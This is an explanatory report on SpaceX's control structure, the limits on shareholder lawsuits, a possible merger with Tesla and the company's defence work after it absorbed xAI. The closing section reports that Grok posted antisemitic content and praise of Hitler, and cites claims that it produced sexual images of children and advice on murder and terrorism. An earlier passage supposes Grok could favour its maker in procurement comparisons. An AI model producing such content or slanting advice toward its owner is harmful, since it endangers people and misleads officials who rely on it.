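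Delaware has also weakened its rules, but to get protection, a controller there still needs approval from either a committee that can refuse the deal or a shareholder vote that he can lose. Under SB 29, a listed Texas company gets the protection without either. This matters more than the difference in how often shareholders win, because most conflicted deals never reach a judge and entire fairness mainly affects what boards do beforehand.

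Defenders can reply that investors know where a company is incorporated and can pay less for its shares if they dislike the law there. This is reasonable for people who bought SpaceX shares at the listing, when the S-1 explained the Texas rules. It is much less convincing for those who already held shares when SpaceX bought xAI. Many of them had invested while SpaceX was a Delaware company, Musk had enough votes to approve the move to Texas without them, and Texas passed SB 29 fifteen months after the move.

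## Shareholders' rights after the listing, and the review of a SpaceX–Tesla merger

SpaceX's minority shareholders had almost no say in the xAI merger and have few ways to challenge it now. The listing in June 2026 gave them regular financial statements and a public market for their shares. It also came with a new charter and bylaws that secure Musk's control and make it harder to sue. A merger with Tesla, which the two companies are negotiating, would be the first large deal between SpaceX and another Musk company under these rules.

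### Votes and the board

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public bought in June, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. On 1 May Musk held about 93% of Class B. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, but it keeps its ten votes if it passes to a family member or certain trusts. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The S-1 contains no expiry date for the extra votes.

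SpaceX gives two figures for Musk's voting power after the listing, 82.4% and 84.4%. Only the higher figure includes 350 million Class B shares that he could get by exercising options, and these add about one percentage point. The rest of the gap seems to come from the dates, because 82.4% fits the number of shares on 31 March and 84.4% fits the number on 1 May.

Class B shareholders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the rest. Musk currently wins both votes, so the 51% rule makes no difference yet, but it would if he sold most of his stake. If he sold his Class A shares first and the other Class B holders kept theirs, he would lose his majority of all votes once he owned less than about 11.5% of the company. He could still choose most of the board with about 3%, because that takes only a majority of the Class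 B shares.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman. In practice he would have to vote for his own removal. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, which is probably their most important power, but SpaceX's directors can't.

Because Musk has most of the votes, SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set pay and choose board candidates, though its audit committee must still be independent. Before the listing, SpaceX had classified five of its eight directors as independent, which met the ordinary standard for the board, but it can stop meeting that standard whenever Musk chooses.

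Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote only if they have held 3% of the shares, or $1 million worth, for at least six months. They must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Everyone except Musk together holds less than 20% of the votes, so nobody can meet this condition without asking him. Musk can also approve most things that need a shareholder vote by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice.

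### Where and how shareholders can sue

SpaceX's bylaws govern where shareholders can bring almost any dispute with the company, its directors or its controller, including claims under federal securities law. A shareholder must first go to the Texas Business Court, a state commercial court that opened in 2024. If the case cannot proceed there, private arbitrators in Houston decide it under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

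Securities fraud claims are the most likely to end up in arbitration. Congress gave the federal courts sole power over most of them, so a Texas state court probably can't hear those. For decades the SEC discouraged companies from going public with compulsory arbitration clauses, but it dropped its objection in September 2025.

Shareholders also give up the right to a jury, and they cannot sue as a class or join their cases together unless SpaceX agrees. The ban on class actions is probably the harshest of these terms for small investors. If someone bought 100 shares at the listing price, for $13,500, and lost a fifth of that because of a false statement, few lawyers would sue SpaceX to recover the $2,700. A hundred thousand people with the same loss would have claims worth $270 million, but they could not combine those claims without SpaceX's consent.

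The arbitration rules discourage them further. If shareholders bring more than three claims over the same events within three years, the rest must wait until the arbitrators decide the first. SpaceX and the claimants then split the fees equally, although SpaceX repays any shareholder who wins on every claim. Another rule could help either side by letting a Texas court review the award for legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact, which courts ordinarily cannot do in an arbitration.

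A derivative suit requires at least 3% of the shares. SpaceX had about 13.1 billion shares after the listing, so 3% was about 392 million:

392 million × $135 = $53 billion

The stake required to sue was worth about $56 billion at SpaceX's market value in early December. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach that threshold. Among the holders in the S-1's ownership table, only Musk and the funds connected to Antonio Gracias owned enough on their own, and neither is likely to sue a board that includes Musk and Gracias. Google may also have enough, although the table does not list its holding. The largest index funds may eventually reach the threshold, but they rarely sue the companies they invest in.

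Even a shareholder with 2% of SpaceX, a stake that would be worth more than $35 billion, could not sue over an overpayment unless other shareholders joined the suit.

### Business opportunities and deals with insiders

The charter also rules out most claims like the one Tesla's shareholders are bringing over the founding of xAI. SpaceX has given up its interest in business opportunities that come to its directors or board observers, even if it could have pursued them itself. It promises to cover its directors and observers against claims that they kept an opportunity or gave it to another company.

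The one exception is an opportunity that comes to a director or officer "expressly and solely" in their role at SpaceX. Musk runs several companies, so one rarely reaches him in only that role. If he started another AI company, a shareholder would have to prove that the opportunity was meant for SpaceX alone.

Waivers like this are common for venture capitalists, who see many deals and would not join a board if the company might have a claim to each one. That is a good reason to cover Gracias or Randy Glein of DFJ Growth, but a weaker one to cover a full-time chief executive. It hardly applies to a chief executive whose other companies already compete with SpaceX for staff, chips and his own time.

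When SpaceX listed, it adopted a policy on related-party transactions that covers deals worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives, holders of more than 5% of any class of shares, and their close relatives and affiliates. The audit committee can reject these deals, and members with an interest in a deal are excluded from its review. Before the listing, it was unclear whether anyone independent of Musk could reject such a deal.

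The policy leaves the committee a lot of freedom, however. Its members consider whatever facts they think relevant, and the S-1 doesn't mention a requirement to compare the price with the market, hire an adviser or explain a decision to shareholders. Some deals, including pay arrangements for executives, are approved in advance. The members also owe their seats to Musk's votes. The policy should work well for a lease or a purchase of batteries, where the committee can find a market price, but without a special committee it would be a weak safeguard in a merger between Musk's companies.

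### The dispute over these terms

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have argued since 2017 against giving founders extra votes that never expire. A founder who is the best person to run a company when it lists may not be the best one twenty years later. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, and if they keep control while owning less of the company, their mistakes cost them less. Bebchuk and Kastiel usually propose an expiry date that the other shareholders can vote to extend.

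The argument about ownership does not yet apply strongly to Musk, because he still owns about 40% of SpaceX and would lose a great deal of money if its shares fell. But SpaceX's rules would let him sell most of that stake without giving up control. The argument about ability eventually applies to everyone, and Musk's heirs can inherit his Class B shares with the extra votes intact.

SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about SpaceX's accounts and disclosures. It didn't need 3% of the shares or a Texas court's permission to do so, since the bylaws bind shareholders, not regulators. Because private lawsuits are so difficult, shareholders depend more on the SEC to find and punish misleading statements. But the SEC polices disclosure, so it generally can't stop a company from overpaying for something if the company describes the deal honestly.

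SpaceX says its rules on lawsuits provide "increased consistency in the application of Texas law". It also says that protecting directors from liability helps it attract good ones, and that its takeover defences make an unwelcome bidder negotiate with the board. The takeover defences add little while Musk has over 80% of the votes, because nobody can take over SpaceX without his agreement.

A better argument for limiting class actions is that the company usually pays when shareholders win a securities case, so current shareholders compensate people who bought at the wrong time, and lawyers on both sides take a share. Many investors both fund and receive these payments. This is an argument against large damages from the company, but it does not justify blocking derivative suits, in which shareholders seek to recover money for the company from a controller.

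SpaceX also acknowledges that its rules may discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive, and that a court could refuse to enforce some of the rules. The bylaws name the federal court in Houston as a fallback if the arbitration clause fails. No court is publicly known to have ruled on SpaceX's version of these terms, but the arbitration clause looks most open to challenge.

### The talks with Tesla

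Investors had speculated about a merger with Tesla all year. In July, *Musk keeps Tesla-SpaceX merger speculation alive, cites growing overlap* (Sriram and Kirkham, 2026) reported that Musk had declined to rule it out but said it had to follow "the appropriate process". The companies already had many joint projects. Morningstar lists Terafab, the chip factory they are planning with Intel, and Macrohard, an AI agent meant to operate a computer as a person would.

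On 20 October 2026 Musk told investors on SpaceX's earnings call that a merger would be "a good idea", and confirmed that both companies had formed special committees to discuss it. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX's committee is to evaluate a potential combination, while Tesla's is to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX. Tesla's mandate is better for its shareholders because it lets the committee consider a contract or a joint venture instead of a merger.

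Tesla's committee also seems able to reject a deal. EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026) reported in November that Tesla's quarterly filing makes any deal depend on the committee's recommendation. The article cites a Bloomberg report that the talks had by then reached the ownership and oversight of the merged company. SpaceX stated in its own filing that its committee had not made a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). The reports do not make clear whether SpaceX's committee can refuse a deal that Musk wants.

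The companies have been discussing an all-stock deal in which Tesla's shareholders would receive SpaceX shares. Both have hired financial advisers, although EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) does not name them. On 3 December CNBC reported that the companies hoped to agree terms by Christmas. The News International's *Tesla and SpaceX reportedly prepare for merger announcement ahead of Christmas* (2026) described this as a plan to "complete" the merger by 25 December, which is unrealistic because Tesla's shareholders would first have to receive the terms and vote.

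Tesla held its annual meeting the same day. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the companies "have not yet reached agreement and we cannot guarantee that we will", according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Aim to Seal Their Merger by Christmas*. She refused to take questions about the merger. Shareholders re-elected her and Musk to the board for three years.

### The five negotiators

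The Financial Times identified the members of both committees on 24 November, according to The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026).

| Negotiator | Side | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Robyn Denholm | Tesla | Director since 2014 and chair since 2018 |
| Kathleen Wilson-Thompson | Tesla | Director since 2018 |
| Jack Hartung | Tesla | Joined in 2025; former executive at the restaurant chain Chipotle |
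| Roelof Botha | SpaceX | Joined after May 2026; worked at PayPal; former head of Sequoia, which invested in xAI |
| Randy Glein | SpaceX | Co-founder of DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor; observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 |

Коммерсантъ's *FT* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the same report, adds that the companies judged all five to be financially disinterested enough to negotiate, but that they all have close ties to Musk. None of the five sits on both boards. The list excludes Ira Ehrenpreis, who sits on both, and the companies also passed over Gracias and Steve Jurvetson, who used to sit on both.

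Judges have disagreed about Denholm's independence. In the SolarCity case, the court praised her for acting independently of Musk. In the 2024 case over his Tesla pay, a different Delaware judge doubted her independence, partly because her own pay as a director had made her rich. Delaware's supreme court later restored Musk's award. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson also formed the committee that recommended his next award, in 2025, which could be worth about $1 trillion and is the largest in history. Its size is a reason to question how hard the two directors bargained with Musk, but it does not prove that they were weak negotiators, because Tesla's shareholders approved it.

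SpaceX's committee is smaller, and both members come from venture capital firms that have done well from Musk's companies. This gives them reason both to get a good price for SpaceX and to stay on good terms with Musk. The board has also lost Donald Harrison, the Google executive who was probably its most independent member when it approved the xAI merger. According to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026), he resigned without any disagreement after eleven years as a director. He may have left because Google and SpaceX increasingly compete in AI.

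Musk says he has kept out of the negotiations. But SpaceX says a deal still needs his approval, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*. His votes give him that power, and no committee could change it, so the negotiators have to guess what he will accept. He also said publicly that the merger was a good idea, so they knew what he wanted before they had finished assessing it.

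### Musk's incentive to underprice Tesla

Musk had little to gain from a wrong price in the xAI merger, because he owned similar percentages of the two companies. He would have much more to gain from one in a merger with Tesla, because he owns about 40% of SpaceX but only about 13% of Tesla, or 20% with his options. His SpaceX stake, not counting restricted shares that he may never earn, is down from 42% because the company has issued shares since the listing began.

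| | xAI merger | Tesla merger |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's stake in SpaceX | 42% | about 40% |
| Musk's stake in the other company | 49% | 13% to 20% |
| Wrong price that would benefit him | xAI too high | Tesla too low |
| His net gain from a $100 billion mispricing | $7 billion | $20 billion to $27 billion |

This time, Tesla's shareholders are most at risk. If Tesla sold for too little, SpaceX's minority shareholders would gain along with Musk, so the weakness of SpaceX's committee is less of a concern on price. Those shareholders could still lose if the merger was bad for SpaceX at any likely price.

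In early December Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion and SpaceX $1.88 trillion, according to *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜* (胡, 2026). At those values Tesla's shareholders should get about 47% of the merged company. They would get about 43% at the rounded values in The News International's November report, which were $1.5 trillion for Tesla and just over $2 trillion for SpaceX. The difference of four percentage points is worth more than $140 billion, and different ways of counting SpaceX's shares may explain part of it.

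Market prices are still much better evidence of value than anyone had for xAI, although the talks have affected them. 李 cites a Reuters figure showing that Tesla's shares had risen by almost 14% since Musk confirmed the discussions. If that rise reflects hopes of a generous offer, SpaceX's negotiators should not treat it as part of Tesla's own value. Committees often avoid this problem by using prices from before the first news, but here rumours had circulated for most of the year.

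Musk's pay could matter more to him than the exchange ratio. His 2025 Tesla award is about 424 million restricted shares, worth roughly $180 billion in early December if he earned them all. The committees have to decide what happens to the award's targets when Tesla stops being a separate company, and easier targets could be worth tens of billions of dollars to him. One of his SpaceX awards also depends on SpaceX's market value, which would rise by more than $1 trillion on the day it absorbed Tesla. Unless the terms adjust for acquisitions, the merger would bring him much closer to that award's targets without making either business more valuable.

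Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argues that a merger would dilute everybody's holdings except Musk's. Musk's percentage of SpaceX would also fall, from about 40% to somewhere around 30%, but the complaint has force for votes. If Tesla's shareholders received ordinary Class A shares at current market values, Musk would have about 72% of the votes in the merged company. Tesla's shareholders can outvote him now but would never be able to do so again. An independent negotiator for Tesla should ask for a higher price or limits on Musk's control in return.

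### The votes a merger would need

SpaceX's shareholders would have to vote on buying Tesla, but Musk has enough votes to win alone. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote when a listed company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones, and SpaceX would have to issue several times that many.

A merger would need votes in favor from more than half of all Tesla shares, or at least 1.98 billion votes, according to EconoTimes. Not voting is therefore effectively a vote against the deal. When Tesla's shareholders voted on the xAI investment in November 2025, they cast about 2.45 billion votes, including abstentions. At the same turnout, 81% of the votes would have to be for the merger.

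This is why small shareholders' votes are so important. In September the SEC cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes retail investors' shares the way the board recommends (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). ExxonMobil started a similar scheme in 2025, which its shareholders could choose to join. Such a programme helps people who would otherwise forget to vote, and many of Tesla's small shareholders support Musk, but they would be giving their votes to the board before seeing the merger price.

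The rule counts Musk's own shares, so it doesn't require approval by a majority of the shares held by others (a majority-of-the-minority vote). If he could vote 20% of Tesla's shares, he would supply about 790 million of the votes needed, and holders of only 38% of the remaining shares would have to agree. Neither company has announced a separate vote for the other shareholders. Tesla's committee could insist on one, as Tesla's board did for SolarCity.

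Section 21.606 of the Texas Business Organizations Code sometimes requires a much stricter vote. It restricts mergers between a public Texas company and an "affiliated shareholder", someone who owns at least 20% of the voting shares or has done so in the past three years. Mergers with that person's affiliates are restricted too. For three years after the shareholder reaches 20%, the merger needs the support of two-thirds of the shares that the shareholder and their affiliates don't own. The restriction does not apply if the board approved the merger, or the transaction that took the shareholder to 20%, before the shareholder reached that level.

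The rule almost certainly does not apply at SpaceX. Musk has owned far more than 20% of the company since its early years, so the three-year period ended long ago.

Tesla is a harder case because Musk holds close to 20%, and the exact figure depends on whether options and unearned shares count. Counting options, he reached 20% well before Tesla moved to Texas in 2024. His latest awards may have taken him past 20% again, but Tesla's board approved them in advance. The rule therefore probably doesn't apply to Tesla either, although a shareholder could dispute the dates.

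If it did apply, the merger could easily fail. Approval would require about 2.1 billion votes, two-thirds of the shares that Musk does not own. In November 2025 the other shareholders cast only about 2 billion votes, so even unanimous support from those who voted would not have been enough.

Legal experts told The Business Times that objecting shareholders could do little (*Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, 2026). Texas generally gives holders of listed shares no right to demand cash when they receive other listed shares, so Tesla's shareholders would lack that right, which xAI's had in Nevada. Shareholders who lose the vote could sell on the market, before or after the merger. They could also try to sue over the price in their own names, which may avoid the 3% rule, but Texas law would require them to prove something close to fraud.

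### How the process compares with February

| | xAI merger | Possible Tesla merger |
|---|---|---|
| Special committee | None on record | One at each company |
| Musk's role | Sole director of xAI, chief executive of SpaceX | Outside the talks, by his account; must approve the result |
| Financial advisers | None disclosed | Hired by both companies |
| Vote that Musk could lose | None known | Tesla's |
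| Terms public | More than three months after closing | Before Tesla's vote |
| Time | Signed and closed within three days | More than six weeks of talks, no agreement yet |

Musk and his boards clearly know how to use the safeguards that the xAI merger lacked. They are probably using them now because of the vote at Tesla, where Musk cannot approve the merger alone and needs big investors to believe that someone bargained for them. Tesla's duty to publish the terms and the publicity around any merger between two listed companies are further reasons. The law on conflicts of interest does not explain the change. Texas protects the directors of a listed company whether or not they form a committee. That protection was less certain for SpaceX in February, yet it formed no committee then.

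The committees could still prove weak. Neither company is known to have asked a Texas court to confirm that its committee members are independent. The reported Christmas target also leaves little time to examine a deal of more than $3 trillion, although both companies publish accounts and the advisers have had since October to prepare. If Tesla's negotiators rejected an offer, obtained a better one or won a separate vote for the other shareholders, that would be good evidence that the process was real.

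An agreement could also reveal more about the earlier merger, by giving the public its first valuation of xAI from advisers to a buyer or seller that Musk could not outvote. To decide how many SpaceX shares Tesla's owners should receive, Denholm's committee has to value SpaceX, including xAI. Tesla would then have to tell its shareholders how the negotiators reached the price and summarise any fairness opinion from its bankers.

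## A defence contractor that owns an AI developer and a social network

The US government, like shareholders, depends on how Musk runs the merged company. SpaceX says that federal agencies provided about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, which is roughly $3.7 billion. The armed forces need it to launch their satellites, and NASA needs it to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Since February 2026, SpaceX has also owned a chatbot that the Pentagon uses and a social network that authorities in Europe and Brazil have fined.

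### What SpaceX does for the government

SpaceX builds some of the satellites it launches for the military and the intelligence agencies, and sells the armed forces a secure version of Starlink called Starshield. It is also developing a version of Starship for NASA that can land on the Moon. Five of its largest known government contracts total about $17 billion, paid over many years.

| Customer | Work | Approximate value |
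|---|---|---|
| Space Force | 28 national security launches, awarded in April 2025 | $5.9 billion |
| National Reconnaissance Office | Network of spy satellites, signed in 2021 | $1.8 billion (reported) |
| NASA | Astronaut flights to the space station | $4.9 billion |
| NASA | Moon lander based on Starship | $4.0 billion |
| NASA | Vehicle to bring down the space station | up to $0.8 billion |

Estimates of the defence work alone vary. Three days after the merger, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) put SpaceX's Defense Department contracts at more than $3 billion in a letter to the Pentagon. *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026) put them at $8 billion in October. The two figures probably measure different things, since a contract's maximum value is usually much larger than the money the department has committed so far.

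The senators also cited an estimate that SpaceX launched 83% of all spacecraft in 2024. Most of those were its own Starlink satellites, so the figure overstates how much other customers rely on SpaceX. The Pentagon also has launch contracts with United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, but neither launches nearly as often.

### Grok at the Pentagon

xAI was already a Pentagon supplier when SpaceX bought it. In July 2025 the department chose it, along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. TheBlaze puts xAI's contract at $200 million, which was the most it could earn, not a guaranteed sum. That September xAI offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, presumably to win users and not to make money. In December it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil,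 the military's internal AI platform, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. (The Trump administration uses this name for the Defense Department.)

Three weeks after the merger, a defence official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Until then Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available there, but the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over its safeguards and might soon have needed to replace Claude, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including SpaceX but not Anthropic (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). A July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists eight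 companies, including Oracle.

Grok took longer to reach GenAI.mil. eWeek's *US Department of War Expands GenAI.mil Platform With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target. The Department of War announced the launch nine months after the platform opened, which puts it around September. By then the platform had 1.7 million users. The product's full name is "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", and the department has cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information.

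The merger changed which company sells Grok to the military and the brand Grok carries, but there is little sign that it won xAI the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon had picked xAI twice before SpaceX bought the company, and its quarrel with Anthropic gave it a separate reason to look for other models.

### Security clearances and foreign influence

A company needs a facility security clearance before it can do classified work. For most defence contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to grant one. It examines the company's senior managers and checks whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the official definition, which Warren and Kim quote, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has "the power, direct or indirect" to steer it in a way that could expose classified information or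 harm classified work.

A contractor must report any foreign interest that holds 5% or more of its voting shares, any foreign directors, and large foreign debts or income, as well as later changes to any of these. DCSA's requirements then depend on how much power the foreign interests have. If a foreign shareholder cannot choose a director, the contractor's board can usually satisfy the agency with a formal resolution to keep that shareholder away from classified information. If foreign interests control the company, American directors approved by DCSA may have to run the classified work on their own.

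The xAI merger was relevant to these rules because it gave xAI's foreign investors shares in SpaceX and added a subsidiary whose product the military wanted for classified systems. That subsidiary normally needs its own clearance if its staff handle classified material, but SpaceX's cleared staff could do the work instead. It is not publicly known which arrangement the company and the Pentagon chose, or whether DCSA looked at the merger.

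SpaceX discloses that it has to maintain measures with the Department of War to mitigate foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but doesn't describe them. They may be no more than a board resolution, which would be normal for an American-controlled company with some foreign shareholders.

### Which foreign investors came in through xAI

The best-documented foreign holders are Saudi. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), put $3 billion into xAI's Series E round. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg estimate that HUMAIN's xAI shares became a 0.24% stake in SpaceX.

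Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, owned a stake in Twitter from 2011 and stayed invested through both mergers. It had also put $400 million into each of two earlier xAI funding rounds (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*). It ended up with 42.4 million SpaceX shares, or 0.34% of the company (Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO*). The prince owns another 0.29% himself, according to Fast Company Middle East. PIF also has an indirect interest in SpaceX through its 16.87% stake in Kingdom Holding (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake*).

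Fortune (2026) names several more Gulf investors, and The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures* (2026) describes Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala as one of SpaceX's largest investors.

| Investor | How it invested | Known stake in SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | Twitter, X and xAI | 0.34% |
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | Not stated | 0.29% |
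| HUMAIN (Saudi state) | xAI | 0.24% at the merger |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, from December 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI, from December 2024 | Not disclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI's last round | Not disclosed |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi state) | SpaceX | Not disclosed |
| International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi (Abu Dhabi) | SpaceX, in 2022 | Not disclosed |

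The three Saudi stakes total 0.87% of SpaceX. If all three consist of Class A shares, they carry about 107 million of the company's 64 billion votes, or less than 0.2%. The merger also diluted these investors. HUMAIN's $3 billion bought about 1.2% of xAI, five times the percentage it now holds of SpaceX. It now has less influence over the AI business but also has a stake in the rockets and military satellites.

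The undisclosed stakes could be larger. Semafor explains that the Gulf holdings fall below the reporting thresholds for the S-1, which lists holders of more than 5% of a class of shares. A fund could have owned almost 345 million Class A shares, worth $46 billion at the listing price, without being listed. Some funds also tried to buy more in June. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reports that PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares. Even $5 billion would have bought less than 0.3% of SpaceX.

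The merger ended any special rights attached to xAI's stock. None of SpaceX's eight directors when it listed came from a Gulf fund. Certain investors have an agreement with SpaceX that lets them require the company to register their shares for public sale, but this only makes the shares easier to sell. Public reports do not show whether any Gulf investor has other rights, such as access to private information.

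Business ties may give Saudi Arabia more influence than its shares do. HUMAIN and xAI are partners in a planned 500-megawatt AI data centre in the kingdom. A government that hosts expensive equipment can delay permits, restrict power or change the terms of the deal. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has used the project to influence SpaceX's military work, and SpaceX could presumably abandon one data centre. But FOCI reviews should consider this leverage along with the shareholdings.

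### Review by the foreign investment committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

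SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably did not trigger a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), because both companies were American and so is Musk. The Gulf funds' earlier investments in xAI are more likely to have triggered one. But a stake of 1% or 2% with no special rights would normally fall outside CFIUS's powers, even if the investor belongs to a foreign state. SpaceX describes these powers in general terms and does not name a deal that CFIUS examined. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so this omission is only weak evidence that it examined none.

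### What the senators asked about China

Warren and Kim's letter was mainly about Chinese investment in SpaceX. They relied on reporting by ProPublica and the Financial Times and on court testimony by Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership. Kahlon testified to routing money from China through the Caribbean to buy SpaceX shares. ProPublica also reported that some Chinese investors had bought shares directly. Separately, in 2021, SpaceX cancelled a $50 million investment involving the Chinese company LEO Group after the deal became public.

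The senators asked the Pentagon eleven questions, with a deadline of 20 February. They wanted to know how many shares were owned by investors with ties to China, whether those investors could see private information about contracts or technology, and whether the Pentagon had carried out a FOCI review. They also said the purchase of xAI made their concerns more pressing. No reply is publicly known.

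SpaceX's S-1 later answered one of the eleven, whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation requirements. The more important questions remain open.

The testimony is good evidence that some Chinese money reached SpaceX, but not that it bought influence. The Financial Times described tens of millions of dollars, and even $100 million would have been about 0.01% of a company worth $800 billion. Concealment is the more serious problem, because DCSA cannot assess investors it doesn't know about. Since the listing, Chinese investors have been able to buy Class A shares on the open market, where they get the same information as everyone else.

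Musk's control of the votes protects SpaceX from foreign shareholders, but it also makes him the best person for a foreign government to pressure if it wants to influence the company. Warren and Kim point to Tesla's tax breaks and regulatory victories in China. President Trump kept Musk out of a classified Pentagon briefing on China in 2025, saying that "Elon has a lot of business in China". A merger with Tesla would put its Shanghai factory inside a major defence contractor. DCSA would have much more reason to examine that than HUMAIN's 0.24% stake.

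### Conflicts of interest in procurement

Federal procurement rules are meant to stop a contractor's other business from giving it an unfair advantage or biasing its advice. The government's contracting officer must check for such conflicts before awarding a contract, and can exclude the company or require safeguards, such as a barrier between two of its teams. A senior official can waive the rules. A losing bidder can challenge the award before the Government Accountability Office or in court.

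The rules recognise three main kinds of conflict, and each could arise at the merged company.

| Conflict | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | SpaceX sees a competitor's prices in documents that officials put into Grok |
| Biased ground rules | SpaceX helps to write the requirements for a contract and then bids for it |
| Impaired objectivity | Officials use Grok to compare suppliers, and SpaceX is one of them |

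The example of comparing suppliers is close to a use the Department of War advertises. Its announcement of Grok for Government mentions "market research analysis for acquisition professionals", the people who decide what the military buys and from whom. The department has also cleared Grok for a category of sensitive data that can include companies' confidential bids.

Nobody has yet shown that Grok favours SpaceX or that SpaceX can read what officials type, and no bid protest over the merger has drawn public attention. The conflict of interest also predates the merger, because Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, and contracting officers can take a bidder's affiliates into account. Other suppliers have similar conflicts. Amazon, for example, sells AI services to the Pentagon and has a satellite network that competes with Starlink. GenAI.mil offers several companies' models, so officials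 can at least check one against another, and the Pentagon could forbid using any model to judge its maker's bids.

Musk's personal role is harder to defend. In October 2026 Tiarsmith reported that the Pentagon had given him a part in shaping which weapons the country builds next. He could use that role to steer the choice towards his own company's products. Procurement rules mainly cover work that companies do under contract, so ethics law governs a personal adviser's conflicts of interest. A criminal statute bars government employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. It covers Musk only if he formally counts as an employee, paid or unpaid.

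### Trouble that spread from X to Starlink

In August 2024 Brazil's supreme court froze Starlink's money in the country because of X's alleged breaches of Brazilian law. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but the court treated Starlink and X as parts of one group. About 11 million reais (roughly $2 million) of the fines it then collected came from Starlink's account.

This is the clearest documented case of X's problems affecting SpaceX, and it happened eighteen months before the merger. Separate ownership gave Starlink little protection. The merger probably makes such orders easier to justify, because SpaceX can no longer argue that X belongs to somebody else. An American court may still protect SpaceX's assets from X's creditors because X is a subsidiary, but a foreign court may decide otherwise, and Starlink has accounts, licences and equipment in many countries.

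The sum in Brazil was trivial, and Starlink kept serving its customers there. A more serious dispute could affect the US government, for example if a country suspended Starlink's licence over posts on X while American forces were relying on the network there, though this has not happened.

The AI business could also compete with the government for rockets. SpaceX warns investors in its S-1 that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional US government contracts, partly to reach its "orbital compute goals". The warning covers new work, not launches SpaceX has already promised, and many risks that companies list in an S-1 never occur. Still, this is a direct way that buying an AI developer could make SpaceX less useful to the Pentagon.

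### Grok's record

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that led it to imitate the tone of users' posts. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced xAI's $200 million contract.

On 15 March 2026 Warren (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, objecting to Grok's use in classified systems. She cited reports that the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, had both raised concerns. She also mentioned antisemitic content, sexual images of children and advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Bloomberg Government's *xAI’s Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026) reports that she asked for a copy of the agreement and warned of serious risks to the safety of military personnel. The Pentagon has not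 published the agreement. Six weeks after her letter, it signed the wider deal for its classified networks.

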